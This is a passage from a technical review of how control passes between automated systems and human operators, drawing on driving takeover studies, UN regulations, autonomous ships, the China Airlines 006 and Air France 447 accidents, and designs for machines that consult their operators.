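One way to resolve the dispute is to assign authority to each stage of a task rather than to the whole task. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that researchers at the Dutch institute TNO designed for supervising a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. They divided each decision into four stages (observe, orient, decide and act) and used an eight-level NASA scale whose numbers do not match Sheridan's. At NASA's level 4, the machine proposes ranked tasks and the person selects one. At level 6, the machine acts on goals the person has set, and the person can intervene only after it has started.

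The researchers first built one interface that used level 4 throughout and another that used level 6 throughout. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario with growing time pressure and found advantages in each, so the team combined them:

| Stage | What the machine does | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Gathers, filters and ranks detections (level 6) | Open the detailed data |
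| Orient | Proposes an interpretation and gives its reasons (level 6) | Check it against unfiltered information |
| Decide | Ranks possible actions and explains the ranking (level 4) | Choose one, or create another |
| Act | Waits for approval of critical actions (level 4); carries out routine ones and reports them (level 6) | Approve critical actions; override routine ones where physically possible |

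Two more experts preferred different levels for different stages. Four experts are enough to find obvious faults in a design but too few to show that it would reduce errors at sea. Van Tuijn and colleagues list mode confusion among its risks, since an operator may forget which actions need approval. They would let commanders consent in advance by setting the rules before a mission and locking critical tasks to human approval.

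Their description of that approval is inconsistent. They say in one place that the machine executes a critical action only after the operator approves it, but in another that it may also proceed when a visible countdown expires. An operator busy with a different boat could then authorise an escalation by failing to notice the countdown.

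## How much time a person needs to take back control

A countdown to an automatic action is fair to the operator only if it lasts longer than the operator needs to respond. The same applies to the time a machine allows when it hands back control. Most evidence on how long people need comes from driving, where researchers have timed thousands of takeovers.

At level 2 of the SAE's scale for automated vehicles, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to intervene at any moment. At level 3, the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request, and must then respond.

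### The parts of a takeover

Suppose a level 3 car approaches roadworks that its software cannot handle while the driver is reading a phone. The driver has to:

1. notice the request;
2. look up, put down the phone and get hands and feet into position;
3. rebuild a model of the process, including the car's speed, the nearby traffic and the reason for the request;
4. decide whether to brake, change lane or carry on;
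5. act;
6. stabilise the car, holding speed and lane position without overcorrecting.

These steps can overlap or happen out of order. A startled driver may grab the wheel before knowing whether the next lane is free.

Researchers usually stop timing at step 5. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first conscious input. Studies generally detect this input when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. A short takeover time therefore shows that the driver acted quickly, but not that they understood the traffic or had the car under steady control.

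### The safe-time condition

Let *G* be how long the machine can guarantee safety after it requests a handover, and *R* the longest time the person may need to reach stable control. The handover is safe only if *G* > *R*.

The tank controller stopped acting as soon as it sounded the alarm, so its operator had only as much time as the process allowed. Assuming customers lose their supply when the level falls below 1.1 m, the operator had 30 minutes at the original rate of fall, but only seven and a half after returning the valve to its usual setting. A hasty first action can therefore leave a person too little time to correct it.

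*R* is a maximum, so an average cannot replace it. If the driver faints, *R* has no upper limit. Designers can reduce *R* by requiring the driver to stay awake and in the seat, but they cannot rule out a heart attack. They can instead give the machine a fallback that it can complete alone. If the machine waits for a time *W* and the fallback takes a time *M*, the condition becomes *G* > *W* + *M*. Engineers can measure or choose both *W* and *M*, so the guarantee no longer depends on *R*.

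### Average takeover times

The largest synthesis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

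Takeover times vary so widely partly because drivers take longer when they have more time. They averaged 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in low-urgency ones. With time to spare, a driver may check the mirrors or adjust the seat first, so takeover time reflects when people choose to act as well as how soon they can.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which gives better evidence of cause and effect:

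| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 s slower |
| Driver holding a device | 1.33 s slower |
| Driver's eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Sound added to a purely visual request | 1.41 s faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Driver able to anticipate the request | 0.54 s faster |

The figures for closed eyes, sound and anticipation come from five or fewer studies each. Age had no consistent effect, possibly because older drivers are more cautious and act promptly even when they do not need to.

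Averages also hide the slow drivers, who matter most for safety. Takeover times varied more between drivers in conditions with longer average times, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. The reported averages also usually left out participants who never responded.

### Takeovers at the driver's own pace

Many takeovers will not be emergencies. A car that can drive itself only on motorways can predict its exit several minutes ahead. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied this situation in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* because earlier research had concentrated on urgent requests.

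Twenty-six people drove on a simulated motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h). The car repeatedly prompted them to take over or hand back control, and the researchers told them to comply only when they felt it was safe. In one condition the drivers had nothing else to do while the car drove, and in another they read a magazine. Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, reports a median takeover time of 4.57 seconds without the magazine and 6.06 seconds with it. The slowest takeover, by a driver who was not reading, took 25.75 seconds.

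Eriksson, Banks and Stanton then repeated the test in *Transition to Manual* (2017), with 12 drivers in a Tesla Model S on two English motorways and a safety driver beside them. The median takeover time fell to 3.08 seconds and the slowest to 15.41 seconds. Real danger may have made people quicker, but so may the extra training the motorway drivers had. They could also switch off the automation with a stalk beside the wheel or with the pedals and steering, while the simulator drivers had to find a button on a touch screen.

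Eriksson and colleagues concluded that simulators are valid for comparing conditions, partly because takeover times in the simulator and on the road had a correlation of 0.97. But they sorted each set of times from fastest to slowest before correlating them, and almost any two sets of reaction times will correlate strongly once sorted. The correlation shows that the two distributions have similar shapes, but not that a driver who is slow in the simulator is slow on the road.

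The motorway data also show that a designer who extrapolates from typical takeover times can badly underestimate the longest ones. The middle half of the times spanned only 1.16 seconds. If we fit a log-normal curve, a common shape for reaction times, to the median and that span, it predicts a takeover of 15.41 seconds or longer less than once in 100 million. Yet the study recorded one among fewer than 200 takeovers. That driver may have been waiting for a gap in traffic and might have acted sooner in an emergency.

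### From first input to steady control

Drivers can take much longer to steady a car than to resume control of it. In the simulator study *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and Lai, 2014), the automation switched off either at regular intervals or after the driver had looked away from the road for some time. Drivers took about 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and up to about 40 seconds to stabilise the car. They received no advance request to take over, which probably made them slower.

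Some drivers never fully regain control. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes an experiment in which some participants pressed the brake but did nothing else to avoid a collision. A measure based only on response time would have counted these as successful takeovers. The paper also cites researchers who found that drivers could hardly ever stabilise the car in certain situations, and who recommended that the car stop automatically without requesting a takeover.

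Time pressure can make a person's first response faster but worse. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which drivers with little time to take over reacted quickly but braked or steered violently. Designing for the shortest possible takeover time would therefore be a mistake.

Many experiments give drivers seven seconds between the request to take over and the hazard. This number goes back to a 2013 simulator study by Christian Gold and colleagues, who found that drivers needed at least that much warning to take over safely. Liang and colleagues cite later work that found drivers had poor situation awareness after seven seconds, and other work suggesting that seven seconds may not be enough for most drivers in real traffic. Researchers' recommended warning times range from 5 to 15 seconds.

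Liang and colleagues propose replacing the fixed warning with an adaptive one. The car would predict how long the driver will need, using cues such as where they are looking and whether their hands are free, and add a buffer. In the studies they reviewed, the average takeover took 2.65 seconds, and the recommended warning was a mean of 6.00 seconds longer than that. Part of that buffer has to cover drivers who are slower than average, so not all of it is spare time for stabilising the car.

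An adaptive warning works well for a motorway exit, because the car can issue the request earlier to a driver who is reading. It cannot give the driver more time when an obstacle appears without notice. If the car warns every driver very early, those who see no reason for the request may treat it as a false alarm.

Cars in use can give drivers far less time than any of these intervals. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports tests of two real vehicles that drifted out of their lanes at the limits of their abilities. On average, one car issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who waited for the request would almost certainly have been too late, though an attentive driver might have seen the drift and corrected it.

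### What the times mean at 130 km/h

At 130 km/h a car covers about 36 metres a second:

| Interval | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover in Zhang and colleagues' synthesis | 2.72 s | 98 m |
| Median takeover in the simulator while reading | 6.06 s | 219 m |
| Ten-second warning | 10 s | 361 m |
| Slowest takeover on the motorway | 15.41 s | 556 m |
| Slowest takeover in the simulator | 25.75 s | 930 m |

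With a ten-second warning, an average driver makes the first input with 263 metres left to understand the traffic and steady the car. A driver as slow to respond as the slowest one on the motorway would travel another 195 metres after the ten seconds ended before doing anything.

If the car waits ten seconds for the driver and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop, it needs another nine seconds and 163 metres to stop. It must therefore be able to keep itself safe for a total of 19 seconds and 524 metres. A car can plan that far ahead for a motorway exit on its map, but its sensors may not detect a stationary lorry half a kilometre away, so it must be able to brake or steer around the lorry without waiting for the driver. Takeover requests suit limits that the car can foresee, but the car must handle sudden hazards itself, as it does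 with automatic emergency braking.

### When nobody responds

If the driver does not respond, the car should perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which brings it to the lowest-risk state it can reach. The simplest version is to switch on the hazard lights and brake to a stop in the same lane. A more capable car might move to the hard shoulder first.

Stopping protects an unconscious driver from a high-speed crash and makes it easier for others to help. But a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard, especially at night or just beyond a bend. Stopping on a railway crossing or in a smoke-filled tunnel could be worse than driving on slowly. Other processes have no equivalent of a safe stop. An aircraft has to keep flying until it lands, and a tank controller that closes every valve may cut off a hospital's water.

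The fallback also has to work after the fault that made it necessary. If a car requests a takeover because the camera that watches the next lane has failed, it may no longer be able to reach the hard shoulder safely. Engineers therefore have to check the condition *G* > *W* + *M* separately for each failure, assuming that the car has only the equipment that would still be working.

### Road rules

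UN vehicle regulations now apply the safe-time condition to cars on sale. Regulation 157, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane-keeping systems, which are level 3. It took effect in January 2021 with a top speed of 60 km/h. A revision, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments* (2022), raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and minimal-risk manoeuvres. The revised version, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, has been in force since January 2023.

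The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. The car must issue the demand early enough that it can stop before a foreseeable limit if the driver does nothing. The demand must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still has not taken over, the car must wait at least ten seconds from the start of the demand before beginning its minimal-risk manoeuvre, unless a severe failure requires it to begin at once. If a collision is imminent, the car must take emergency action itself.

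Ten seconds is about four times the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' synthesis, but it is shorter than the slowest takeovers that Eriksson and colleagues recorded. Not everyone can respond in ten seconds, but the rule is defensible because the car can stop safely without the driver. Raising the speed limit made this harder, because in ten seconds the car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h.

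Other provisions reduce the driver's response time. The driver has to stay in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car has to keep checking for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate movements, which is meant to rule out sleep. According to UNECE, the car must also suspend whatever the driver was watching on its built-in displays when it issues a transition demand. This does not interrupt a driver who is using a phone or reading a magazine, even though holding a device was among the largest causes of delay.

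UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems (text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database). Drivers get no guaranteed warning period because they are supposed to supervise the car throughout. The car must monitor whether they are doing so and warn them if they are not. In the safe-time condition, *G* can be close to zero, so the design depends on keeping *R* very short for the whole journey.

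In June 2026 UNECE's vehicle forum adopted a broader regulation for automated driving systems in cars, buses and lorries, including fully driverless ones. It requires a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) notes that the final draft changed the requirements for fallbacks. A vehicle with nobody on board to take over must always rely on its own fallback.

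This regulation, number 185, is not yet in force in December 2026. The United Nations (2026) received the adopted draft on 28 July 2026, and governments have six months from their official notification to object, so the regulation could take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest. Regulation 157 followed the same timetable. The United Nations (2020) circulated it in July 2020, and it took effect the following January. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would stop Regulation 157 from applying to lane-keeping systems approved under the new rules.

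UNECE prepared a parallel global technical regulation under a separate 1998 agreement. The law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that such a regulation takes effect only through each country's rulemaking. Its adoption at the UN therefore does not by itself change what a carmaker may sell in the United States.

### Deadlines at sea

Ørnulf Jan Rødseth and his colleagues, who study autonomous ships, have stated the safe-time condition most directly. They compare the response deadline, which is how long the ship's automation can continue safely before a person must act, with the maximum response time, which is how long an operator may need to reach the controls, understand the situation and act. The operator can rest or attend to another ship while the deadline is longer than the maximum response time, but must already be at the controls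 when it is shorter.

Suppose a ship travels at 12 knots and its operator, in a control centre on shore, may need five minutes to respond. The ship covers one nautical mile in that time. In open water, where the automation can predict 15 minutes ahead, the operator can safely be away from the controls. Near a harbour, a fishing boat might turn across the ship's path half a nautical mile ahead. The operator would then have at most two and a half minutes to respond, so they should be at the controls before the ship enters those waters.

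This approach suits ships, whose deadlines range from seconds to hours, because it does not fix one interval for every voyage. However, the automation must predict its own deadline reliably, and another vessel's sudden turn can shorten that deadline. Ships also need a fallback. A ship can hold position only while its engines work, can anchor only in shallow enough water, and may run aground or block a channel if it drifts.

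The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been writing a code for autonomous ships. In 2025, its Maritime Safety Committee planned a voluntary code for May 2026, followed by time to gather experience. It planned to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. So in late 2026 no mandatory international code applies, and a ship's flag state and the countries whose waters it uses still have to approve its arrangements.

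### What simulator studies leave out

People in takeover experiments expect to be asked to take control. In Eriksson and Stanton's simulator, a request came every 30 to 45 seconds, so drivers had plenty of practice and little time to become absorbed in a magazine. In 92 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, the same people took part in several conditions, and a single earlier takeover made drivers about a second faster.

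Drivers whose job is to expect trouble are faster still. Eriksson and colleagues report that Google's professional test drivers took an average of 0.84 seconds to respond to failures of its prototypes, over 272 events. An owner whose car has driven itself to work for six months without a request to take over has little reason to expect one, and may also have lost some vigilance and skill and forgotten what the request sounds like.

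The extra 1.19 seconds taken by participants who closed their eyes is also of little use for predicting how a sleeping driver would respond, because those participants were awake and waiting for a signal. Someone who has just woken up may be able to grab the wheel within seconds but remain confused for minutes.

Experiments are also too small to measure rare failures. Researchers would need about 300,000 takeovers, all within a given time limit, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100,000 exceeds it. Zhang and colleagues had 4,556 participants and warned that their results could not establish a safe warning period. Records from cars in everyday use could eventually supply enough cases if manufacturers also record the takeover requests that nobody answered.

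Zhang and colleagues doubted that new kinds of takeover request would save much more time. They recommended training drivers to take over and giving them more time to do so, using sensors that detect problems further ahead and cars that receive warnings from other vehicles.

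## What the machine should tell the person when its autonomy falls

Extra warning time helps only if the warning contains what the person needs for the next decision. In two airliner accidents, the autopilot failed to provide this information. One autopilot gave no warning as it ran out of control authority, and the other disconnected amid a burst of messages, none of which identified the fault.

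### China Airlines Flight 006

In 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 with 274 people on board, dived near San Francisco. After its outermost right engine lost power, the other three engines pulled the nose to the right, which also tends to roll an aircraft to the right. Pilots normally correct this with left rudder, but the autopilot could not move the rudder. It could only turn the control wheel left, which moves the ailerons and spoilers on the wings.

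US investigators reconstructed what followed from the flight recorder in the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986):

| Time | Control wheel | Bank | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | About 2° left | The engine was running but not responding |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | About 3° left | The engine had flamed out half a minute earlier |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left | About 3° left | The autopilot had reached its limit |
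| 10:13:58 | At the limit | Level | The aircraft was rolling slowly to the right |
| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | 23° right | The captain had just released the altitude hold to descend |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right | The captain disconnected the autopilot |

The aircraft was therefore already banked steeply when the captain took over, 67 seconds after the autopilot reached its limit. It fell more than 10,000 feet in the next 33 seconds and rolled completely over. The captain regained control only after the aircraft came out of cloud. Two people suffered serious injuries.

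Apart from the falling airspeed, the only sign of the growing problem was the angle of the control wheel, which the captain did not regularly check. When the autopilot could no longer hold the wings, they levelled from a slight left bank, which for 15 seconds looked like an improvement on the attitude indicator.

The captain was watching the airspeed. When he took over, he had to work out how far the aircraft had rolled, how much the autopilot had been correcting and what correction was missing. He had applied no rudder, and ten seconds later he had turned the wheel 59° to the right, the direction the aircraft was already rolling.

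The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments. It listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor, but also found that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. The captain could have avoided this by following the procedure in Boeing's training manual, which was to trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred, then disconnect the autopilot and finish trimming by hand. Losing an engine in cruise did not count as an emergency, and crews had coped with the same engine losing power on two earlier flights.

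### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The flight-control computers normally use the middle of three speed readings. If one reading differs too much from the others, they reject it and average the remaining two. If those two also disagree, the computers reject them and change the control law, the rules that convert the pilots' stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. They also change the control law if the speed they are using drops by more than 30 knots in a second.

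At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the control law changed from "normal" to "alternate". In normal law the aircraft cannot stall, even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. Alternate law removes that protection and leaves only a stall warning.

Eleven seconds later, the pilot who was not flying said that they had lost the speeds and that the aircraft was in alternate law. The crew had therefore noticed the central fact but did not connect it with the procedure for unreliable airspeed. According to the BEA, the aircraft displayed no message that the computers had detected unreliable speeds, so the crew could not see what linked the messages they did get. The problem looked like a series of separate failures. When the crew practised this fault in a simulator a few months earlier,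 it produced no messages.

Meanwhile the pilot flying had raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed towards 38,000 feet. The flight director, a pair of bars that show a pilot where to steer, had disappeared and then come back in a different mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The BEA thought this might have encouraged the pilot flying to keep the nose up.

The stall warning began to sound continuously at 2:10:51 and stopped after 54 seconds, although the aircraft was still stalled. The measured speeds had become so low that the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings, which trigger the warning, as invalid. When the pilot later began to do the right thing and lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing all 228 people on board.

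| | Boeing 747 | Airbus A330 |
|---|---|---|
| Data in the machine | The wheel angle it was commanding | The rejected speeds and the functions that had shut down |
| What the crew could see or hear | The wheel, the bank and the falling speed | A disconnection alarm, false speeds and a series of messages |
| What the crew had to work out | How much the autopilot was correcting, and that the aircraft needed rudder | That one fault explained the messages, which procedure applied, and that the aircraft could now stall |

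A useful message has to reach people while they can still take it in, so clearer wording might not have saved Flight 447. The stall warning included a voice saying "stall", and neither pilot mentioned it. Another alert had been sounding for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and the continuous stall warning, and the BEA could not rule out that the crew failed to identify the new sound. The BEA also blamed the crew's control inputs and their failure to recognise the stall.

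### Six levels of control

*A framework for describing interaction between human operators* (Lundberg and Johansson, 2020) proposes the Joint Control Framework for analysing such episodes. The analyst marks perception points, where a person or machine can receive information, decision points, where it can choose what to do, and action points, where it can affect the process. These points go on a chart of six parallel lines, with time running from left to right. The analyst can place a chart for the person above one for the machine.

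The lines represent levels of cognitive control, which describe what a perception, decision or action is about. The levels draw on Hollnagel's extended control model and two other traditions. Here they are applied to the 747, which is not one of Lundberg and Johansson's own examples:

| Level | Subject | Example from the 747 |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | What kind of situation this is | An engine problem, or an aircraft about to go out of control |
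| 5. Effects | Overall goals | Keep the aircraft in stable flight |
| 4. Values | Trade-offs between goals | Hold altitude or regain speed |
| 3. Generic | General plans and procedures | Use rudder to balance uneven thrust |
| 2. Implementations | A plan fitted to present conditions | Apply enough left rudder for this speed and thrust |
| 1. Physical | Objects and their states | The wheel is 20° to the left |

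In one of the authors' examples, an air traffic controller clears an aircraft to land. The controller reads the aircraft's position on the radar (a perception at level 1) and recognises that it is ready to land (a decision at level 6). The controller then checks the wind and scans the runway, again at level 1, before giving the clearance. All the information arrives at the lowest level, so the controller has to work out what it means for the higher-level decisions.

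Another example is a planned system for managing drones over a city. It shows congestion as a heat map, at level 4, and lets the operator set a congestion limit at the same level. The automation then blocks some drones from taking off. An operator who doubts its choices has to go down to level 1 and check individual flights.

Levels of automation are distinct from levels of cognitive control. At Sheridan's level 5, for example, a machine needs approval to carry out its suggestion, whether that is a wheel angle or a new goal. The 747's autopilot was highly automated but worked mainly at the lowest levels of cognitive control. It could hold the wings level for hours but could not recognise that the situation had changed.

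Lundberg and Johansson had not measured how difficult the framework is to use compared with others, or tested it through a complete design cycle. Two analysts might also put the same decision on different lines. The framework is still useful for finding places where the machine supplies information at one level and the person has to decide at another.

### Asking for help with one decision

Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, used the framework to design a machine that can ask for help with a decision and keep doing the rest of its work. They later renamed the design the Reduced Autonomy Workspace. It has four steps:

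1. The machine identifies a decision that it cannot settle within its authority or abilities.
2. It determines whether to consult the person, when to do so and how to present the question.
3. The person reads the question and decides whether and how to respond.
4. The machine carries out a solution that fits the response.

While this happens, the machine monitors the person's workload, for example by tracking their eyes and their use of the controls. The person does not have to watch the machine in case it needs help.

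One example is set in a future air traffic control centre. A controller sets goals and makes longer-term plans, while an automated system resolves conflicts between aircraft. Two aircraft, SAS123 and KLM456, are at the same height on crossing paths and would pass closer than the minimum separation of 5 nautical miles. The most efficient solution is to turn SAS123 slightly to the right, but this would take it too close to the border with the next controller's sector. A left turn is also safe but makes the flight longer.

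Aircraft typically have to stay 2.5 miles from a sector border, half the minimum separation, so that two aircraft on opposite sides are always at least 5 miles apart. SAS123's right turn would break this rule by 1.7 miles. If the limit is 2.5 miles, SAS123 would pass 0.8 miles from the border and could come within 3.3 miles of an aircraft obeying the rule on the other side. A controller could call the neighbouring sector and ask for an exception, but the machine has neither the authority nor the means to do so.

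The machine could ask the controller, "Should I turn SAS123 left or right?" This is a level 3 question, about plans. To answer it, the controller would have to look up the aircraft's positions, work out why the choice matters and compare the alternatives. Nylin and colleagues prefer a level 5 question, about goals. The machine tells the controller that the best solution would take SAS123 1.7 miles closer to the border than the rule allows and that it has detected no conflicting traffic in the next sector, then asks whether this is acceptable. The controller then only has to decide whether to seek an exception.

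### When to ask, and what silence means

The machine calculates the latest time it can use an answer, then subtracts a fixed minimum response time to get the latest time it can ask. The controller can also limit how early the machine may ask, because an early question may concern a problem that never develops. Within these limits, the machine looks for a moment when the controller is not too busy.

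The authors give no figures, so suppose the machine needs an answer by 14:10. The minimum response time is two minutes, and the controller accepts questions up to eight minutes ahead. The machine can then ask between 14:02 and 14:08:

| What the controller does | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| Is busy until 14:05, then gets permission from the next sector by 14:07 | Asks at 14:05 and turns SAS123 right |
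| Gets the question at 14:05 but is refused permission | Turns SAS123 left |
| Gets the question at 14:05 but has not answered by 14:10 | Turns SAS123 left |
| Is busy until after 14:08 | Does not ask, and turns SAS123 left |

Silence never counts as permission to break the rule, so it leads to some extra flying but does not make the flight less safe. The countdown in van Tuijn and colleagues' naval interface is riskier, because silence there might authorise a critical action. Nylin and colleagues limit their design to non-critical situations and leave emergencies to alarms and backup systems.

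The timing of the questions adapts because a controller's workload can change from minute to minute. Their level stays fixed because controllers usually work at much the same level and need to know what kind of question to expect. The paper also identifies no way for the machine to detect a change of level as it happens. The fixed level will sometimes be wrong. For example, a controller absorbed in the height of one aircraft may have to stop and think about goals to answer the question.

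If the machine didn't decide whether to ask, it would raise an alarm at every difficulty. If it decided that but ignored timing, it would raise fewer alarms but still interrupt people at bad moments. A question at the wrong level takes longer to answer, which makes it harder to predict how much time the controller will need.

One weakness is that the controller may never hear about a question the machine did not ask. They may see SAS123 turn left and wonder why. A short log entry would explain the turn without interrupting them.

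### Evidence for the design

Nylin and colleagues scripted one scenario in an air traffic simulator. The automated system did not exist, so the aircraft flew as if it had instructed them. The researchers used the replay to plot the sequence on their scores, which shows that the steps can fit together in time. They predict that the design will reduce stressful handovers, but they did not measure controllers' workload, response times or errors, or compare the design with an ordinary alarm.

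The closest evidence from working controllers is the French trial of STAR, in which controllers often delegated part of a solution but had a higher workload under one division of the work. A machine that asks for help may likewise add more work than it saves, especially if each question leads to a call to another sector. A fair trial would use the same traffic to compare a machine that asks well-timed questions, one that raises immediate alarms, and one that always takes the second-best solution.

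The design also depends on a good estimate of workload. Lundberg and Johansson point out that a machine may be unable to tell what an operator is doing from where they look, because different tasks can involve similar eye movements. Actions are more informative. If a controller clears an aircraft to land, for example, the machine can infer that they should have checked the runway, and look back through its data to see whether they did. But a controller thinking through a difficult plan may do nothing the machine can detect, and so appear free to take a question.

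A short, high-level question can also make approval too easy. The machine may wrongly report "No conflicting traffic detected" if it has poor data about the next sector. The Mars landing experiment suggests that background information helps people spot bad advice, so the controller should be able to open the traffic picture behind the question, even if they usually do not need it.

### Gradual loss of function

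A machine can also lose some functions and keep others, as the A330 does when its control law changes. Alternate law removes the protection against stalling, but in pitch the stick still commands the same kind of manoeuvre as in normal law. In direct law, the stick controls the surfaces directly. When the automatic thrust control disconnects, the engines stay at their last setting until a pilot intervenes.

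This preserves useful help, but each step creates another mode for the person to understand. The BEA thought that the pilot flying might not have fully understood what alternate law meant and might still have believed the aircraft could not stall. The change was not very gradual for the crew either, because they lost the autopilot, the automatic thrust control and the stall protection within seconds.

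Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, because gradual decline makes failures harder to notice. The 747 case supports her view, since the autopilot kept the flight looking normal until it had no control authority left. A compromise is to let the system lose functions in stages but announce each loss clearly and tell the person what they must now do.

An autopilot that lost its airspeed data might, for example, hold the pitch and thrust it had been using in cruise and tell the crew that the speeds were unreliable. The BEA says ice crystals usually block a probe for only a minute or two. Engineers would have to show that holding these settings was safe in turbulence and that the autopilot would not hold a bad pitch after a wrong diagnosis. But this approach would give the crew a stable aircraft while they found the right procedure.

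### Early notice of shrinking margins

The 747's autopilot could have warned the crew that its margin was shrinking before it lost any function. Between 10:12:40 and 10:13:10, the control wheel turned from 7° to about 20°. An alert at half the autopilot's limit, about 11.5°, would have sounded at least 33 seconds before the autopilot reached that limit and at least 100 seconds before the captain took over.

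A forecast is harder to get right. At 10:12:40 the wheel had been steady for ten seconds, so a simple extrapolation would have shown no danger. Half a minute later, the same method would have predicted that the autopilot would reach its limit in about 7 seconds, but it took 33. A notice should therefore use both the remaining margin and how fast it is shrinking. Designers also have to test the notice in turbulence and ordinary turns, where large wheel movements may be harmless.

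The message should explain what the margin means. "Control wheel 20° left" describes a physical state that a busy captain still has to interpret. "Roll control nearly exhausted: add left rudder" identifies the danger and the help the autopilot needs. Boeing's procedure had pilots begin trimming the rudder with the autopilot still on, so the crew could have added the rudder without taking over the rest of the flying.

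A machine can report a safety margin only as reliably as its sensors measure it. At the A330's cruising speed, the angle of attack was only about 1.5 degrees below the value that triggers the stall warning, but the aircraft did not display this angle to the pilots. In alternate law it normally shows the stall-warning speed on the speed scale, but that marker disappears when the computers reject the speed readings. The crew can therefore lose sight of the margin when they most need it.

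### Working agreements

Gutzwiller and colleagues proposed in 2018 that people and machines should have a working agreement that sets out in advance who does which task under which conditions, and when those roles change. For an engine failure in cruise, the agreement might have the autopilot hold the wings level, the captain trim the rudder, the first officer call out speed and bank, and the flight engineer deal with the engine. It could also require the captain to take over manually if the autopilot turned the control wheel more than 15°.

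An agreement saves people from negotiating under pressure, but it has to cover everyone and they have to follow it. China Airlines' manual already required the captain to maintain control of the aircraft and call for the right checklist, but according to the NTSB, its emergency and abnormal engine procedures gave the first officer no tasks. The first officer still warned the captain about the falling speed and the bank, but the captain's attention remained on the airspeed.

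People also have to recognise when an agreement applies. The Air France crew had a procedure for unreliable airspeed but did not realise they needed it. If the machine can detect the condition, its message should name both the condition and the procedure.

Working agreements suit foreseeable losses of autonomy, while consultation is more flexible when the facts of a case matter, as with the sector border. A team could also combine them, for example with an agreement that allows the machine to use the left turn whenever the controller is too busy to answer.

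### When partial consultation cannot work

Consulting the person is unsuitable when they cannot answer in time. It works in the air traffic example because the machine has minutes to spare and a safe alternative. An aircraft seconds from hitting the ground has neither, so automatic recovery is better than asking. The 747's crew had time to be consulted when the engine first lost power, but very little once the autopilot had reached its limit.

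The machine also has to detect that it needs help. An autopilot that treats every growing correction as normal will never alert the crew. A machine with a faulty sensor may act on a false reading as if it were correct, as the 737 MAX's MCAS function did. The machine's data therefore need independent checks, and people still have to monitor the process even if they do not watch the machine all the time.

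Some faults affect so many functions that it isn't enough for the machine to ask about one. On Flight 447, bad speed readings affected the autopilot, the thrust control, the stall protection and eventually the stall warning. Asking about each separately would have added to the confusion. The crew needed one message about the common cause, and they needed the machine to keep the aircraft steady while they dealt with it.

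Finally, many questions can arise at once. If a storm blocks several routes, the machine may need ten exceptions in five minutes, when the controller has time to consider only two. It would have to use the second-best solution for the other eight. Each left turn might be safe on its own, but eight aircraft turning left could end up in the same airspace. Designers therefore have to check that the fallback solutions are safe together. They also have to make the machine ask for help with the storm as a whole while there is still time to reduce the traffic.

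## What supervision requires when autonomy rises

When a system needs less intervention, its supervisor has an easier job but, as Bainbridge warned, gets less practice for the times when intervention is necessary.

### How the job changes

Suppose the tank's operator first moves the valve by hand. The owners then install the level controller, and later let it cut customers' supply during a shortage:

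| | Operator moves the valve | Controller holds the level | Controller also cuts supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's actions in a shift | Hundreds | A few | Perhaps none |
| What feeds the operator's process model | The level's response to each action | Displays of level and inflow | A summary, such as "supply normal" |
| What the operator practises | Manual control | Setting targets and finding faults | Reading reports |
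| How trouble shows | The level drifts | The inflow exceeds demand, or an alarm sounds | The controller reports it |

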